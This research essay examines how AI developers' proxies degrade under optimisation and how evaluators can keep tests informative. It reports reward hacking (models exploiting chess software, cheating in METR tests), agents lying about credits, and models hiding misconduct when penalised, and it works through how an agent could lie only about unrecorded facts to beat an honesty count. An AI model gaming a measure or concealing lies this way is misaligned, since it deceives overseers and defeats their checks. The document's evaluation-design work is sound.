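Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't find the breaking point in advance, because measuring the error would require a formula for what they really want. They consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and call for a limit on how hard developers optimise, for example by stopping training early. They are right that nobody can find the breaking point from the proxy alone, but not knowing the tail of the error is no reason to assume that it is heavy. The limit they propose would also be hard to set, because a developer who can't locate the breaking point doesn't know whether a given limit is below it.

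### Experiments with reward models

The classic experiments concern reward models. To train a language model on human preferences, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for human preferences, and some of its predictions are wrong.

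*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) measured what happens when a language model is trained heavily against a reward model, which is a proxy for human preferences. A separate "gold" score stood in for the real preferences. As training moved the language model further from its starting point, the gold score eventually began to fall while the proxy score was still rising. The paper discusses answer length as a possible cause. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

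Developers commonly limit this by penalising the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. A language model could behave exactly as before in nearly all cases and, very rarely, produce an answer with an extremely high score. It would then earn a very high average reward while staying very close, on average, to its original behaviour, without becoming more useful.

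They then checked two reward models for heavy tails, partly by scoring tens of thousands of random or generated texts. The scores looked roughly normal in most of the tests, though one test was ambiguous. This suggests such extreme failures were unlikely with those two models. The evidence is indirect because they could observe only the scores, not the errors. They also acknowledge that errors in practice probably aren't independent of quality.

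Gao and colleagues did not expect their 2022 experiments to capture adversarial effects, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a proxy. They warned that their results might not extend to models that could, and more recent models can. Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers told reasoning models to win against a chess engine. When models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 concluded that the opponent was too strong, they often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests is a similar case.

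These newer findings concern a model manipulating a score during a task, whereas Gao and colleagues measured how real quality changes as training pressure increases. The findings still make it risky to assume that a curve from 2022 would have the same shape for a current model.

### Evolution by passing tests

Selection can also act over several generations of models, as developers reuse the data and designs of models that did well. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studied this with a simulation that involves no language models. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for its effect on an alignment test and another for its real value to the world. Models with better test scores are more likely to have descendants, which inherit their beliefs. Eicher calls a belief "deceptive" if it helps on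 the test but has negative real value, so the word doesn't imply an intention to deceive.

When the two numbers were unrelated, a quarter of the beliefs were deceptive at the start. Selection removed beliefs that did badly on the test, including some valuable ones, and by the end about 35% of the remaining beliefs were deceptive. When the two numbers matched perfectly, no belief was ever deceptive. Stronger selection mainly made the population reach its final state faster and had little effect on what that state was. The quality of the test therefore mattered much more than how strictly the simulated developers applied it.

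Eicher then let descendants swap some inherited beliefs for random new ones, which gave selection new variation to act on. At the strongest setting, the average test score was 0.70 without these mutations and 0.96 with them. The models' real value did not improve. With mutations, it was −0.06 under weak selection and −0.08 under strong selection.

In that version, Eicher drew beliefs from three groups and assumed that the deceptive group did as well on the test as the benign one, on average. The result depends heavily on this assumption, because it means that selection by test score could not have separated the two groups. The simulation can therefore show what follows if a test doesn't distinguish good behaviour from its imitation, but not how often real tests have that problem.

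Another of its results is that about 32% of beliefs were deceptive at the end, when the deceptive group had supplied 10% of the initial beliefs. The increase is smaller than these figures suggest, because beliefs from the other groups can also meet the definition of deceptive, so the initial share was already above 10%.

### Lies that no ledger can expose

Emergence World counts a deception as confirmed only when the town's records contradict the lie, so the count is trustworthy as an observation. But if agents were trained to minimise it, an agent that lied only about unrecorded things would score as well as one that never lied.

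Suppose that a developer uses the count to choose between candidate agents. Some lies are verifiable and others aren't. Let *s* be the average number of extra unverifiable lies that go with each extra verifiable one across the candidates. Choosing an agent with one fewer verifiable lie then changes the total number of lies by

−(1 + *s*).

If some candidates are simply more honest than others, *s* is positive. With *s* = 0.5, an agent with ten fewer confirmed lies tells about 15 fewer in total, so the count understates the improvement. If the two kinds of lie are unrelated, *s* is zero and the total falls by ten. If candidates tend to substitute one kind for the other, *s* is negative. At −0.5, the total falls by only five. At −1.5, it rises by five while the developer sees an improvement of ten.

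The published results provide almost no evidence about the real value of *s*. Across the five towns, the flags that nobody could check had almost no relation to the confirmed lies, which would put *s* at about 0.08. But five towns are far too few for an estimate, and some of those flags may not have marked lies.

Training could also change the relationship. Choosing between existing agents can only find a substitution that one of them already makes, whereas training can create a new one. For example, the Claude agents falsely claimed to be out of credits. An agent trained to avoid confirmed lies could stop making such claims, or it could admit to having three credits and falsely say that it had promised them all to a friend. No ledger records promises, so either change would bring the count of confirmed lies to zero. If the developer also rewards the agent for the credits it collects, the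 false promise would earn more reward than honesty.

More generally, researchers have found that penalising visible signs of misconduct can lead a model to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it. In this example the agent doesn't need to hide its lie, because the count doesn't include it, even though evaluators can read it in the log.

### When does optimising a proxy work?

Optimising a measure can still be worthwhile. Every trained system is made by optimising some proxy, and many of these systems are useful. An agent trained on the ledger would probably become more truthful about its own credits, which would be worth having even if it became no more honest about anything else.

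Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, report a small example of optimisation working. Their software repeatedly rewrote an agent's prompt to raise its score on training tasks, without changing the model. On 134 held-out household tasks, the agent's success rate rose from about 66% to 75%. It solved 20 tasks that it had failed before and failed 7 that it had solved. The same method produced no gain on a simulated shopping site.

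The agent had therefore learned something about household tasks in general, not just the ones it practised on. But the held-back tasks used the same scoring rule as the training tasks, so this check would not have revealed a flaw in the rule.

A proxy is most likely to remain useful under optimisation if its errors are modest and unrelated to quality, and if the easiest way to score well is to do what the developer wants. Programming tests meet the last condition when they check the finished program thoroughly and the answers aren't available to copy. The amount of optimisation also matters, because choosing the best of three versions of a model rarely exposes an extreme error in the proxy, while training for millions of steps gives such errors many more chances to appear.

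A developer can test whether a proxy still works by comparing it with a more careful measure of the same property at several levels of optimisation. If both improve together, there is no sign of trouble yet. In the example with the 10-point fault, careful checks of the winners would show average quality of 1.1 with ten candidates, 1.6 with 100 and 1.0 with 1,000. The developer could also see a hint of the fault in the scores alone, because the average winning score would rise from about 4 with 100 candidates to about 8 with 1,000, a much bigger jump than a bell curve would produce. That jump would be a good reason to look at how the winner got its score, though the developer might mistake it for a breakthrough.

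The measure that takes more work has to be able to catch errors that the easier one misses. Two measures of honesty that both rely on the ledger will agree, however much an agent lies about things the ledger doesn't record. An experimenter could instead give an agent private information, have another agent ask about it, and compare the answer with that information. The experimenter would know the truth even though the town kept no record of it. If agents trained on the ledger were also more honest in these conversations, that would be good evidence that the training had improved more than the ledger count.

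## What happens when social outcomes are used to train models?

Several teams have trained models on the outcomes of simulated social life. *Agentopia* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2026) simulated ten years in the lives of 100 agents and then fine-tuned a language model on the behaviour that earned the highest rewards. Other teams have trained models on ratings of single conversations, which are short enough for people to check. Where people did check, they found that the models had improved, but by less than the automatic ratings indicated.

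### Ten simulated years

Agentopia's agents live in self-contained fictional communities. Each agent has a profile, a position in the community and a state that changes over time. An environment model supplies public events, arranges encounters, determines the outcomes of activities and revises the agents' profiles once a year. The main experiments used Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large model from Alibaba.

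Each simulated week, an agent plans its week, contacts others to arrange meetings, carries out its activities and reviews what happened. The software then updates the records and, at set intervals, calculates rewards. *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (Luo, 2026) describes this cycle, which Luo kept when he adapted the software for a small computer.

The agent's prompt includes recent weekly diaries, along with scratchpad files that the agent can edit. Older diaries drop out, so a detail from year two is still available in year eight only if the agent copied it into a scratchpad.

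One run uses 13.7 billion tokens in 567,000 model calls, according to a summary of *Agentopia*. That is about 5,700 calls per agent, or 11 per simulated week, including any calls to the environment model. In Emergence World, Kade took 4,122 actions in about two weeks. An agent in Agentopia may therefore not make many more decisions in a simulated decade than an agent in Emergence World makes in two weeks.

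### From a good life to training data

The life reward is a number meant to mirror human well-being. The software tracks an agent's vitality and four kinds of fulfilment, including mood, and Luo describes a subjective reward based on the fulfilment scores. In *AutoPersonas*, a paper from the company Latrix, Li (2026) notes two limitations that the Agentopia team acknowledges: the social feedback comes from AI models rather than people, and it is hard to make the simulation's numbers correspond to real societies.

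The team used this reward for rejection sampling, which generally works as follows:

1. Run the current model many times and record its trajectories, meaning the prompts it received and what it wrote in response.
2. Score each trajectory, in this case by life reward.
3. Throw away the trajectories with low scores.
4. Fine-tune the model on the rest, so that it becomes more likely to write similar things in similar situations.
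5. Test the new model, and repeat the process if it still has room to improve.

The method is simple and fairly stable because the model only imitates text that it or another model has already produced. But it imitates everything in a successful trajectory, including the parts that didn't contribute to the success. If an agent had a good year because it helped its neighbours, but it also happened to flatter its boss, the fine-tuning reinforces both behaviours.

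Luck is a bigger problem in a simulated life than in a programming task. Some agents start in a better position or happen to meet kinder people, so choosing the highest-scoring lives partly means choosing the luckiest. Comparing agents that start from the same position would remove some of the luck.

### What improved in Agentopia?

The fine-tuned model led to higher well-being in the simulation. Agents running on it were respected by 24.2% more of their peers and liked by 15.9% more. Outside the simulation, the model's overall score on CoSER, a test of how well models play fictional characters, rose by 15.6%. Within that test, its score for anthropomorphism (how human the character seems) rose by 23.7% and its score for fidelity to the character rose by 16.4%.

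Higher well-being is the least surprising of these results, because the team selected the training data for it. It shows that the training worked as intended, but not that the agents' lives improved in ways the reward doesn't measure.

The peers' opinions are only slightly more independent. An agent can become popular by being helpful or by telling everyone what they want to hear. Respect rose more than liking did, which is some evidence against pure flattery, but AI agents supplied both opinions. If the peers also ran on the fine-tuned model, they may have become more generous. To rule this out, researchers could put a few fine-tuned agents among peers that run on the original model and compare them with original agents in the same positions.

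CoSER is the best of the three checks, since the life reward plays no part in its scores. However, language models do the scoring, and they disagree, so the size of a gain can depend heavily on which model is the judge. In *EvoRS* (2026), a study of reward systems for open-ended tasks such as role-play, three judges gave the same untrained 8-billion-parameter model 63.6, 71.9 and 58.1 on CoSER. After training with the study's method, the model's score rose by 0.1, 2.8 and 2.6 points respectively.

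A simpler explanation for the CoSER result is that fine-tuning on any Agentopia trajectory might improve role-play, since every trajectory shows a model playing a character for a long time, whether the character's life goes well or badly. The best control would be a second model fine-tuned on the same number of randomly chosen trajectories. If it did equally well on CoSER, the life reward would have contributed nothing to the gain.

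None of these gains measures honesty. A lie that keeps a friendship intact could raise the well-being of both friends, and training would then reward the lie. The gains also don't show how the model would behave in a harsher world, such as Emergence World. A model that learned to get along with friendly neighbours might do badly there, or it might avoid feuds that other models start. Running the original and fine-tuned models in the same town would be a good test.

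### Five agents on a laptop

Luo's version has five agents in one apartment, all using a compressed 8-billion-parameter model on a single consumer graphics card. He planned three runs of 52 weeks. Two finished, and the third stopped after 50 weeks because the next week's prompt was too long. A full run took 33 to 40 hours.

Luo's work shows that an individual researcher can run such a society for a simulated year. It doesn't test Agentopia's main claim, because he did no training. His three runs total 770 agent-weeks, about 1.5% of the 52,000 in one full Agentopia run, and he left out the school and workplace settings.

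The records would also have made poor training data. About 10% of the activity records had at least one missing field. Among the complete records of agents' solo activities, 14% to 18% repeated an earlier text by the same agent word for word, apart from punctuation and capital letters, and about another 5% were nearly the same as a recent one. In short early tests, the agents' weekly reflections had begun to repeat exactly after three to five weeks. The repetition stopped when Luo varied the questions that prompted them.

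Luo added scores for physical and mental health, which the same small model updated each week from the event logs. Agents started with 80 out of 100 for physical health and 70 for mental health. At the end of the three runs, none of the fifteen physical health scores or fifteen mental health scores was below its starting value, and eleven of the physical health scores were exactly 100. These scores aren't the life reward, but if a life reward behaved like this, rejection sampling would have little basis for choosing between lives, because most would score equally well.

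Luo added automatic summaries of older weeks to the agents' memory, but a run without them also lasted 52 weeks with no deaths or health warnings. His two attempts at a run without the health system broke down in weeks 21 and 38. He therefore does not claim that either the summaries or the health system improved the agents' behaviour.

Li found even more repetition in a separate test, in which eight models each generated 40 days of events for a character. Over rolling five-day windows, 95% to 98% of events fell into a category of action that had already occurred. Some repetition is normal, since most people also eat, work and talk to the same colleagues every week. A second measure, based on broader themes, is more worrying, with 79% to 88% repetition. Latrix has a commercial interest here, because it has built a remedy, the details of which it keeps secret. Still, if simulated lives are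 this repetitive, ten simulated years may contain much less than ten years of social experience.

### Learning from a judge's ratings

*SOTOPIA* (2023) introduced a much shorter kind of social simulation. Two agents receive characters, a situation and private goals, such as persuading a friend to join a trip. They then talk, and a language model rates the conversation on seven dimensions. The most important is goal completion, scored from 0 to 10.

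In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used these ratings for training, much as Agentopia later used the life reward. In each round, GPT-4 invented 100 social tasks, and agents with different characters held ten conversations about each. GPT-4 rated the conversations, and the team fine-tuned a small model, Mistral-7B, on the highly rated ones. The best version learned first from GPT-4's conversations and then from its own.

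On the hardest tasks, GPT-4 rated this fine-tuned model 5.71 for goal completion and an agent running on GPT-4 itself 5.89. Human raters gave them 4.29 and 5.25. GPT-4's rating was 1.42 points above the human one for the fine-tuned model, but only 0.64 above it for the GPT-4 agent. Stricter human raters could explain why both scores were lower, but not why the gap was larger for the fine-tuned model, so GPT-4 overrated the model that had learned from its ratings.

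The fine-tuned model had still improved, with human raters scoring it 0.91 points higher than the original model on average over the seven dimensions. Together with the changes on the other six dimensions, that average implies that goal completion rose by about 1.35 points. The raters also rated the model's characters as more believable and better at relationships.

The training had mixed side effects. In one scenario, the model played a character who wanted to injure someone. The original model stuck to the plan in all nine conversations, while the best trained version did so in four, the same as GPT-4. But the two versions trained in only one of the stages stuck to the plan every time and used more toxic words than the original. The version that learned only from its own conversations also lost almost six points on a general-knowledge test. One scenario with nine conversations is a small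 sample, but it shows that similar training on the same rating can have different effects on behavior.

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, went further by rewarding individual remarks. GPT-4o read each finished conversation and estimated how much each remark had contributed to the result. The reward for remark *t* was

*r*ₜ = *G* × *A*ₜ,

where *G* is the rating of the whole conversation and *A*ₜ, between 0 and 1, is the remark's estimated contribution. The team did this for goal completion, relationships and gaining knowledge, averaged the three after putting them on the same scale, and used the result as the reward in reinforcement learning.

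The judge had to rate remarks with hindsight for training to help. When it saw only the conversation up to each remark, training did not improve goal completion over imitating GPT-4o.

The team also asked people to rate three of the models on goal completion.

| Training | GPT-4o's rating | Human rating | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOTOPIA-π method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
| Reinforcement learning, goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
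| Reinforcement learning, all three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

The first improvement was real by this standard, since both ratings rose by almost 0.4. Adding the other two rewards raised the rating from GPT-4o by another 0.60 but the human rating by only 0.09. From the first row to the last, the human rating rose about half as much as GPT-4o's.

Yu and colleagues say that their model's gains don't come from reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward. They note that human ratings rose too, and that the correlation between human and automatic ratings was highest for the final model, at 0.87. A high correlation means that people and GPT-4o agreed about which conversations were better, but it doesn't rule out that GPT-4o rated all of them too highly. The human ratings support the more modest claim that the model improved, but the last part of the measured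 gain was mostly inflation in GPT-4o's ratings.

An agent can also complete its goal by deceiving others. Yu and colleagues observe that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better deal. SOTOPIA has dimensions for following social rules and keeping secrets, but the reward used three other dimensions, none of which directly penalises lying.

### Can a program check the outcome?

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a program to do most of the judge's work in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* Their benchmark, HICO-Bench, has 180 everyday situations in which two agents need to agree on a plan. In one, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a presentation. She only wants him to review a slide if she can attend, but he has to present in her place if she can't. Only Maya knows whether she can attend. Each situation comes in two versions that need different plans,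 so an agent that always offers the same help fails at least one.

After the conversation, each agent separately records what the two agreed to. A program checks that the records match and that the plan meets both agents' private conditions. A language model then checks that the conversation supports the plan, for example that neither agent made up the authority to approve it. The agents succeed only if they pass both checks.

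Across thirteen models, 36% of the conversations with a goal rating of at least 8 out of 10 failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher average rating than Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.61 against 9.54) but succeeded in 52% of tasks, compared with 83% for Gemini. A pleasant conversation that ends with Leo preparing the wrong presentation can still get a high rating, so training on such ratings partly rewards pleasantness.

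Kang and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the two checks, with 80% of the reward for the program's check and 20% for the judge's. To find out which remarks had helped, they stopped after each turn and asked the agent what plan it would record at that point. They did this in both versions of the situation. Once the agent could know the fact that differed between them, its credit in each version was

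(1 if its plan fits this version, otherwise 0) − (1 if its plan from the other version fits, otherwise 0).

An agent that offers the same help in both versions gets no credit. If Leo asks whether Maya can attend and adjusts his plan to her answer, he gets credit at that turn. The final turn's reward shrinks by the credit already given, so the total for the conversation stays the same.

The success rate rose from 20.4% to 28.3%, or from 49 to 68 of the 240 test tasks. Two standard training methods with the same reward reached 60 and 63 tasks. The new method's five-task lead over the stronger of these is too small to show which is better, particularly since that standard method was trained on only half as many situations.

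Most of the improvement came from the judge's check. Conversations that passed it rose from 62 to 85, while workable plans confirmed by the program rose only from 119 to 127, even though the program's check made up most of the reward. In a small blinded trial, two experts agreed with all of the program's decisions but only 82% of the judge's. The program's check therefore remained reliable after training, but it showed the smaller improvement.

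The experts also compared conversations from the original and trained models. They found the trained model more helpful in 8 of 24 pairs and the original more helpful in 5. If the two models were equally helpful, a split at least that uneven would occur 58% of the time.

### Did the gains carry over?

The gains in these shorter simulations mostly held when the partner model changed. Yu and colleagues' gains held with five different partner models. In HICO-Bench, the model was trained with a fixed copy of the original model as its partner. When paired with a copy of itself instead, it still succeeded in 28.3% of tasks, compared with 21.9% for the original model paired with itself, so it hadn't just adapted to one partner.

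Changing the judge is a weaker test, because language models may share a preference for agreeable conversations, and adding more of them as judges wouldn't reveal it. Yu and colleagues' gains also held with five judges, but human raters saw only half of the improvement. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) found that its method beat a standard one according to three judges, but it warns that nobody had compared two of its judges with human raters in SOTOPIA.

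There is less evidence about new settings. Kang and colleagues' model also did better in SOTOPIA without further training there, but this was judged by GPT-4o's ratings, and their own benchmark shows how often high ratings accompany failed plans. Their training method also worked well on a negotiation task, raising the share of talks that ended in agreement from 36% to 64%. But they trained the model on that task, so the result shows that the method transfers, not that the behaviour does. Even within HICO-Bench, training did not improve the success rate for dividing shared resources, which stayed at 17.5%.

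This evidence suggests that a social measure can remain partly valid after models are trained on it. The SOTOPIA ratings still correctly indicated that the models had improved, but comparison with human ratings showed that they increasingly overstated the improvement. Agentopia's life reward has no comparable check, because its well-being scores and peer opinions come from AI models and CoSER measures role-playing ability. The role-play gain is a good reason to take simulated societies seriously as a source of training data, but it doesn't establish whether a model trained on the life reward treats others any better.

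## How can an evaluation stay informative while its results are used?

Evaluators usually want developers to act on their results, but each time developers do, the next result becomes harder to interpret. Evaluators can slow this down by hiding parts of the test, telling developers less about their scores, or changing what they measure.

### Held-out worlds

A held-out evaluation is one that developers neither train on nor use to choose between versions. For a society of agents, it is hard to decide how much the held-out part should differ from the rest. A new random seed (the number that determines a program's chance events) changes who meets whom, but an agent trained in Emergence World would already have learned the town's tools and that its ledger records every credit. It is safer to hold out a whole family of worlds with different rules and conflicts, such as a fishing village that shares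 one stock of fish.

Melting Pot is a test suite for agents trained by reinforcement learning that separates the rules of a world from the other players in it. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that each scenario pairs a world with a set of co-players to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar partners.

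*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that applied this idea to language-model agents. Twenty-five teams submitted scaffolds for the same small model, Google's Gemma 2. The teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested their agents on 14 hidden ones with unfamiliar co-players. Copies of a team's agent were the majority in some scenarios and a minority among the organisers' agents in others. The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1.

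Several participants said that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than on the hidden ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted, meaning that they had adapted to details of the practice scenarios. But some of the hidden scenarios included uncooperative co-players, so they may instead have been harder. Running an untuned agent on both sets would help to separate the two explanations. If its score fell just as much, the hidden scenarios were harder.

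The contest also held out less than it seems, because both phases used the same five situations, including a strike and haggling between merchants, with changes to the time, place and number of players. The results therefore don't show how the agents would handle a kind of social problem they had never practised.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the study of 60 benchmarks mentioned earlier, found that keeping test data private did little to stop benchmarks from saturating, or losing their ability to separate the best models. But only four of the 60 were private. Even if none of those four had saturated, that would have been weak evidence that privacy helps, because 29 of the 60 were saturated and four picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. A private benchmark can also saturate for the good reason that models have learned to do the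 task.

Held-out worlds take a lot of work to build, and outsiders can't check them for mistakes. They can also leak. An evaluator who reaches a model through its developer's servers sends the developer every prompt from the hidden world. The evaluator then needs either a copy of the model on other hardware or an agreement that the developer won't keep or read the prompts.

### The Ladder

Even if the questions stay hidden, participants can learn something about the correct answers from their scores. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and a participant submits 500 sets of random answers. The participant keeps the sets that scored above 50% and, for each question, takes the answer that most of them gave. This combined set would score about 58% on the test, but only 50% on new questions.

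Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, tried this attack on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels. They compared their method, the Ladder, with that of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions and at the time reported scores to five decimal places. As the number of submissions grew, the scores reported under Kaggle's method rapidly became less accurate, while the Ladder's error stayed small.

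The Ladder releases a new score only if it beats the best score released so far by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats that best score. It also rounds each new score to a multiple of the margin. The table shows an example with a margin of two points.

| Version | Score on the hidden test | Needed for a new score | What the developer sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.0 | Any score | 70 |
| 2 | 71.3 | Above 72 | 70 |
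| 3 | 69.1 | Above 72 | 70 |
| 4 | 72.8 | Above 72 | 72 |
| 5 | 73.6 | Above 74 | 72 |
| 6 | 74.7 | Above 74 | 74 |

The developer can't tell that version 2 did better than version 3, so it can't use such small differences to work out the hidden answers. After the first result of 70, the displayed score can rise fewer than 15 times, however many versions the developer submits. But the developer also doesn't learn of small, real improvements, such as version 5's, until they add up to more than the margin.

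Blum and Hardt prove that the displayed score differs from the true quality of the best version so far by at most about

(log *k* / *n*)^(1/3),

up to a constant factor, where *k* is the number of submissions, *n* is the number of test cases, and scores run from 0 to 1. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 raises this limit by only 44%.

When the Ladder was used to rescore the 1,785 usable submissions to a real Kaggle competition, the ranking hardly changed. This suggests that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition. It is weaker evidence of how well the Ladder limits overfitting, because the participants had barely overfitted.

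The protection weakens if one participant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If a company entered 27 variants under separate names, the test would have to be about 27 times as large to keep the same accuracy, so the organiser should apply one Ladder to all of the company's entries.

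### The reusable holdout

The Ladder is meant for a leaderboard, where only the best score matters. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a method for developers who want to ask many different questions about their system. The developer has full access to one set of data, and a program guards a second, hidden set. For each question, the program:

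1. calculates the answer on both sets;
2. returns the answer from the open set if the two are close, so the developer learns only that they agree;
3. otherwise returns the hidden answer with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget;
4. stops answering when the budget runs out.

Suppose that the threshold is four points and the budget is ten. An agent makes true statements in 90% of the open conversations and 88% of the hidden ones, so the program returns 90%. The developer then trains the agent on the open conversations. The rates become 96% and 85%, the program returns something like 84%, and nine deductions remain. (The full method also adds noise to the threshold, so that the developer can't locate it exactly.)

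Dwork and colleagues tested this on 20,000 random data points, half of them hidden. The labels had no connection with the data, so no method's true accuracy could exceed 50%. When an analyst used an ordinary hidden set to help select 500 variables and then measured accuracy on the same set, it came out above 63%. With the reusable holdout, the measured accuracy was close to 50%. In another test, 20 of the variables were related to the labels, and an analyst using the reusable holdout could still find a good predictor.

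The main drawback is the budget, since a developer whose system often overfits will soon get no more answers. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of overfitting failures the method can handle grows only with the square of the hidden set's size.

Both methods protect against overfitting to a particular sample of test cases, but neither fixes a bad indicator, such as a ledger score that misses unrecorded lies.

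### Why a handful of long runs isn't enough

These guarantees assume many independent test cases. In a long-horizon evaluation, it is safest to count each run as one case, as explained earlier. If a developer tests ten versions and *n* is 20 runs, the Ladder's error formula gives 0.49, about half the scale, leaving out the constant. It gives 0.12 for 1,000 submissions to a test with 4,000 questions. A better method wouldn't help much, because Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error much below (log *k* / *n*)^(1/2), which is 0.34 for the 20 runs.

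The reusable holdout needs even more data. With the constants in the published proof, an evaluator needs about a million test cases to get ten answers that are all within ten points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues prevented overfitting in their experiment with looser settings than the proof requires, so the practical requirement is much lower, but there is no reason to think it is as low as 20 test cases.

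The margin is also hard to set. Suppose a town's honesty score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the evaluator averages five runs per version. A version that is no better than the last will then beat it by more than two points 38% of the time. To reduce this to 5%, the evaluator would need either a margin of about 10 points, which would hide most real improvements, or about 135 runs per version.

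Evaluators can get more cases by adding short tests, such as many brief conversations with copies of an agent that has saved memories. They could use the Ladder to limit feedback from these tests and reserve the long runs for a few decisions. But if the memories all come from one town, the conversations are not independent.

### Who runs the test, and who sees the scores?

When a developer runs its own evaluation, the same people can see the hidden cases, choose which version to release and decide which scores to publish. An independent evaluator can separate those roles by running the hidden cases itself and returning only limited results.

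The evaluator should also record each time the developer saw a result. If five-run averages vary as much as in the example above, the best of ten equally good versions will look about seven points better than it is. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many versions there were.

Developers would also need to disclose which evaluations and logs they had trained on, because outsiders can't reliably find out. Ulurmak and Kurban compare several methods for detecting test material in a model's training data and conclude that none can certify the data as clean. Some need access to the model's internal probabilities, and others miss reworded text. A finding of "no contamination" therefore only means that one method, with a certain level of access, didn't find any.

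Developers and evaluators have made narrower arrangements. For example, Andon Labs allows its transcripts to be used only for diagnosis, and AI Digest has a policy of not rewarding success. OpenAI says its graders do not see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. This helps preserve the reasoning's value as evidence, because penalties can teach a model to conceal misconduct. The reasoning may still be inaccurate, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answers, so training on the answers can also change the reasoning.

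All three arrangements depend largely on trust. Separation also slows repairs, since an engineer who can't see the failed conversation may not understand what went wrong. And it can't stop a developer from reading the published description of a test, building a similar one and training on that.

### Changing the indicators

Evaluators can also replace indicators or worlds before developers have much time to adapt to them. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* suggests doing this with co-players by adding newer agents to the test as they become available.

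Such changes make scores from different years hard to compare. Suppose last year's agent scored 70 in the old worlds and this year's scores 78 in the new ones. If the evaluator also runs last year's agent in the new worlds and it scores 75, five of the eight points came from easier worlds and three from a better agent. This method requires that the old model still be available and that both agents get enough runs. Evaluators can also link the years by keeping some old test cases as anchors, as Ulurmak and Kurban recommend, but developers have had the most time to adapt to those cases.

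A related check compares an indicator developers have trained on with one they haven't. The data company Scale AI did this for school mathematics by writing new problems to match GSM8K, a popular public benchmark, in style and difficulty. According to Ulurmak and Kurban, some leading models did about equally well on both sets, while certain Phi and Mistral models did noticeably worse on the new problems. Models with larger gaps tended to show stronger signs of having seen the public problems. An evaluator with only the public scores couldn't have told the two groups of models apart.

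Social behaviour is harder to match in this way, because two measures of honesty can differ in difficulty as well as in whether developers have trained on them. The untrained measure also stays untrained only while nobody acts on its results. A developer who rejects a version because of its score on a secret honesty check has begun to select on that check, even without knowing what it contains.

### What should evaluators publish, and when?

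Open logs let outsiders correct mistakes, but they can also end up in training data. Ulurmak and Kurban describe the same trade-off for benchmarks in general, where keeping test cases private limits outside checks but publishing them can shorten their useful life.

Canary strings, the unique markers that let developers filter a file out of training data, can also help evaluators check whether a model trained on that file. An evaluator gives the model the first half of the string and sees whether it produces the rest. If it does, the model has probably trained on the file or on another page that quotes the string. If it doesn't, the file may still have been in the training data, because models don't memorise everything they train on.

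An evaluator could also keep a world's logs private until it has stopped using that world. This would protect, at least for a while, against retellings that leave the string out. If developers train new models every few months, a one-year delay would keep the logs out of the training data for several of them. But until the logs were released, outsiders couldn't check the evaluator's claims. If Akkil and colleagues had waited a year to publish their tables, readers would have had only the company's one-sentence summary of how the Claude agents behaved.

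One compromise is to publish the counts for each agent and each run immediately, and the full conversations later. The counts would let readers catch many errors but would teach a future model little about how to do well in the world. On the last day, the evaluator could also publish a cryptographic hash of the logs, a short code that anyone can calculate from the files and that changes if somebody edits them. Readers could then confirm that the logs released later are the originals. A few outside researchers could read everything earlier under a confidentiality agreement, but the public would then have to trust them too.

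### A protocol for a 15-day evaluation

Suppose a developer has used the ledger of a public town to train its agents to make true statements about their own credits. An independent evaluator has the versions from before and after this training, and wants to know whether the ledger score is still a good guide to honesty.

The evaluator fixes the design in advance. Each version gets ten runs in the public town and ten in hidden worlds, five in each of two families. That makes 40 runs of 15 days, with ten agents per run. If an agent cost as much as one in AI Village did in June 2026, the total would be very roughly $130,000. Before the start, the evaluator also writes down the prompts, the indicators, the exact version of any LLM judge, the rules for human intervention, and what happens to the scores if all the agents in a run die early. The evaluator then publishes a hash of this document.

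Every run has two indicators. The first is the share of agents' statements about their credits that match the ledger. The second is the share of honest answers agents give when the evaluator has other agents ask them about private information it gave them. Agents may refuse to answer, and the evaluator counts refusals separately so that withholding information doesn't count as lying.

**What developers know.** Developers have the public town's rules, tools and ledger indicator. They are also told that hidden worlds and a second indicator exist, because an undisclosed test would be hard to defend if its results affected a release. Afterwards, they learn only whether each of the two checks below found a problem. However, the evaluator immediately reports any serious danger to people outside the test, in enough detail for developers to fix it. The evaluator then records the disclosure and stops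 using the affected material as a hidden test.

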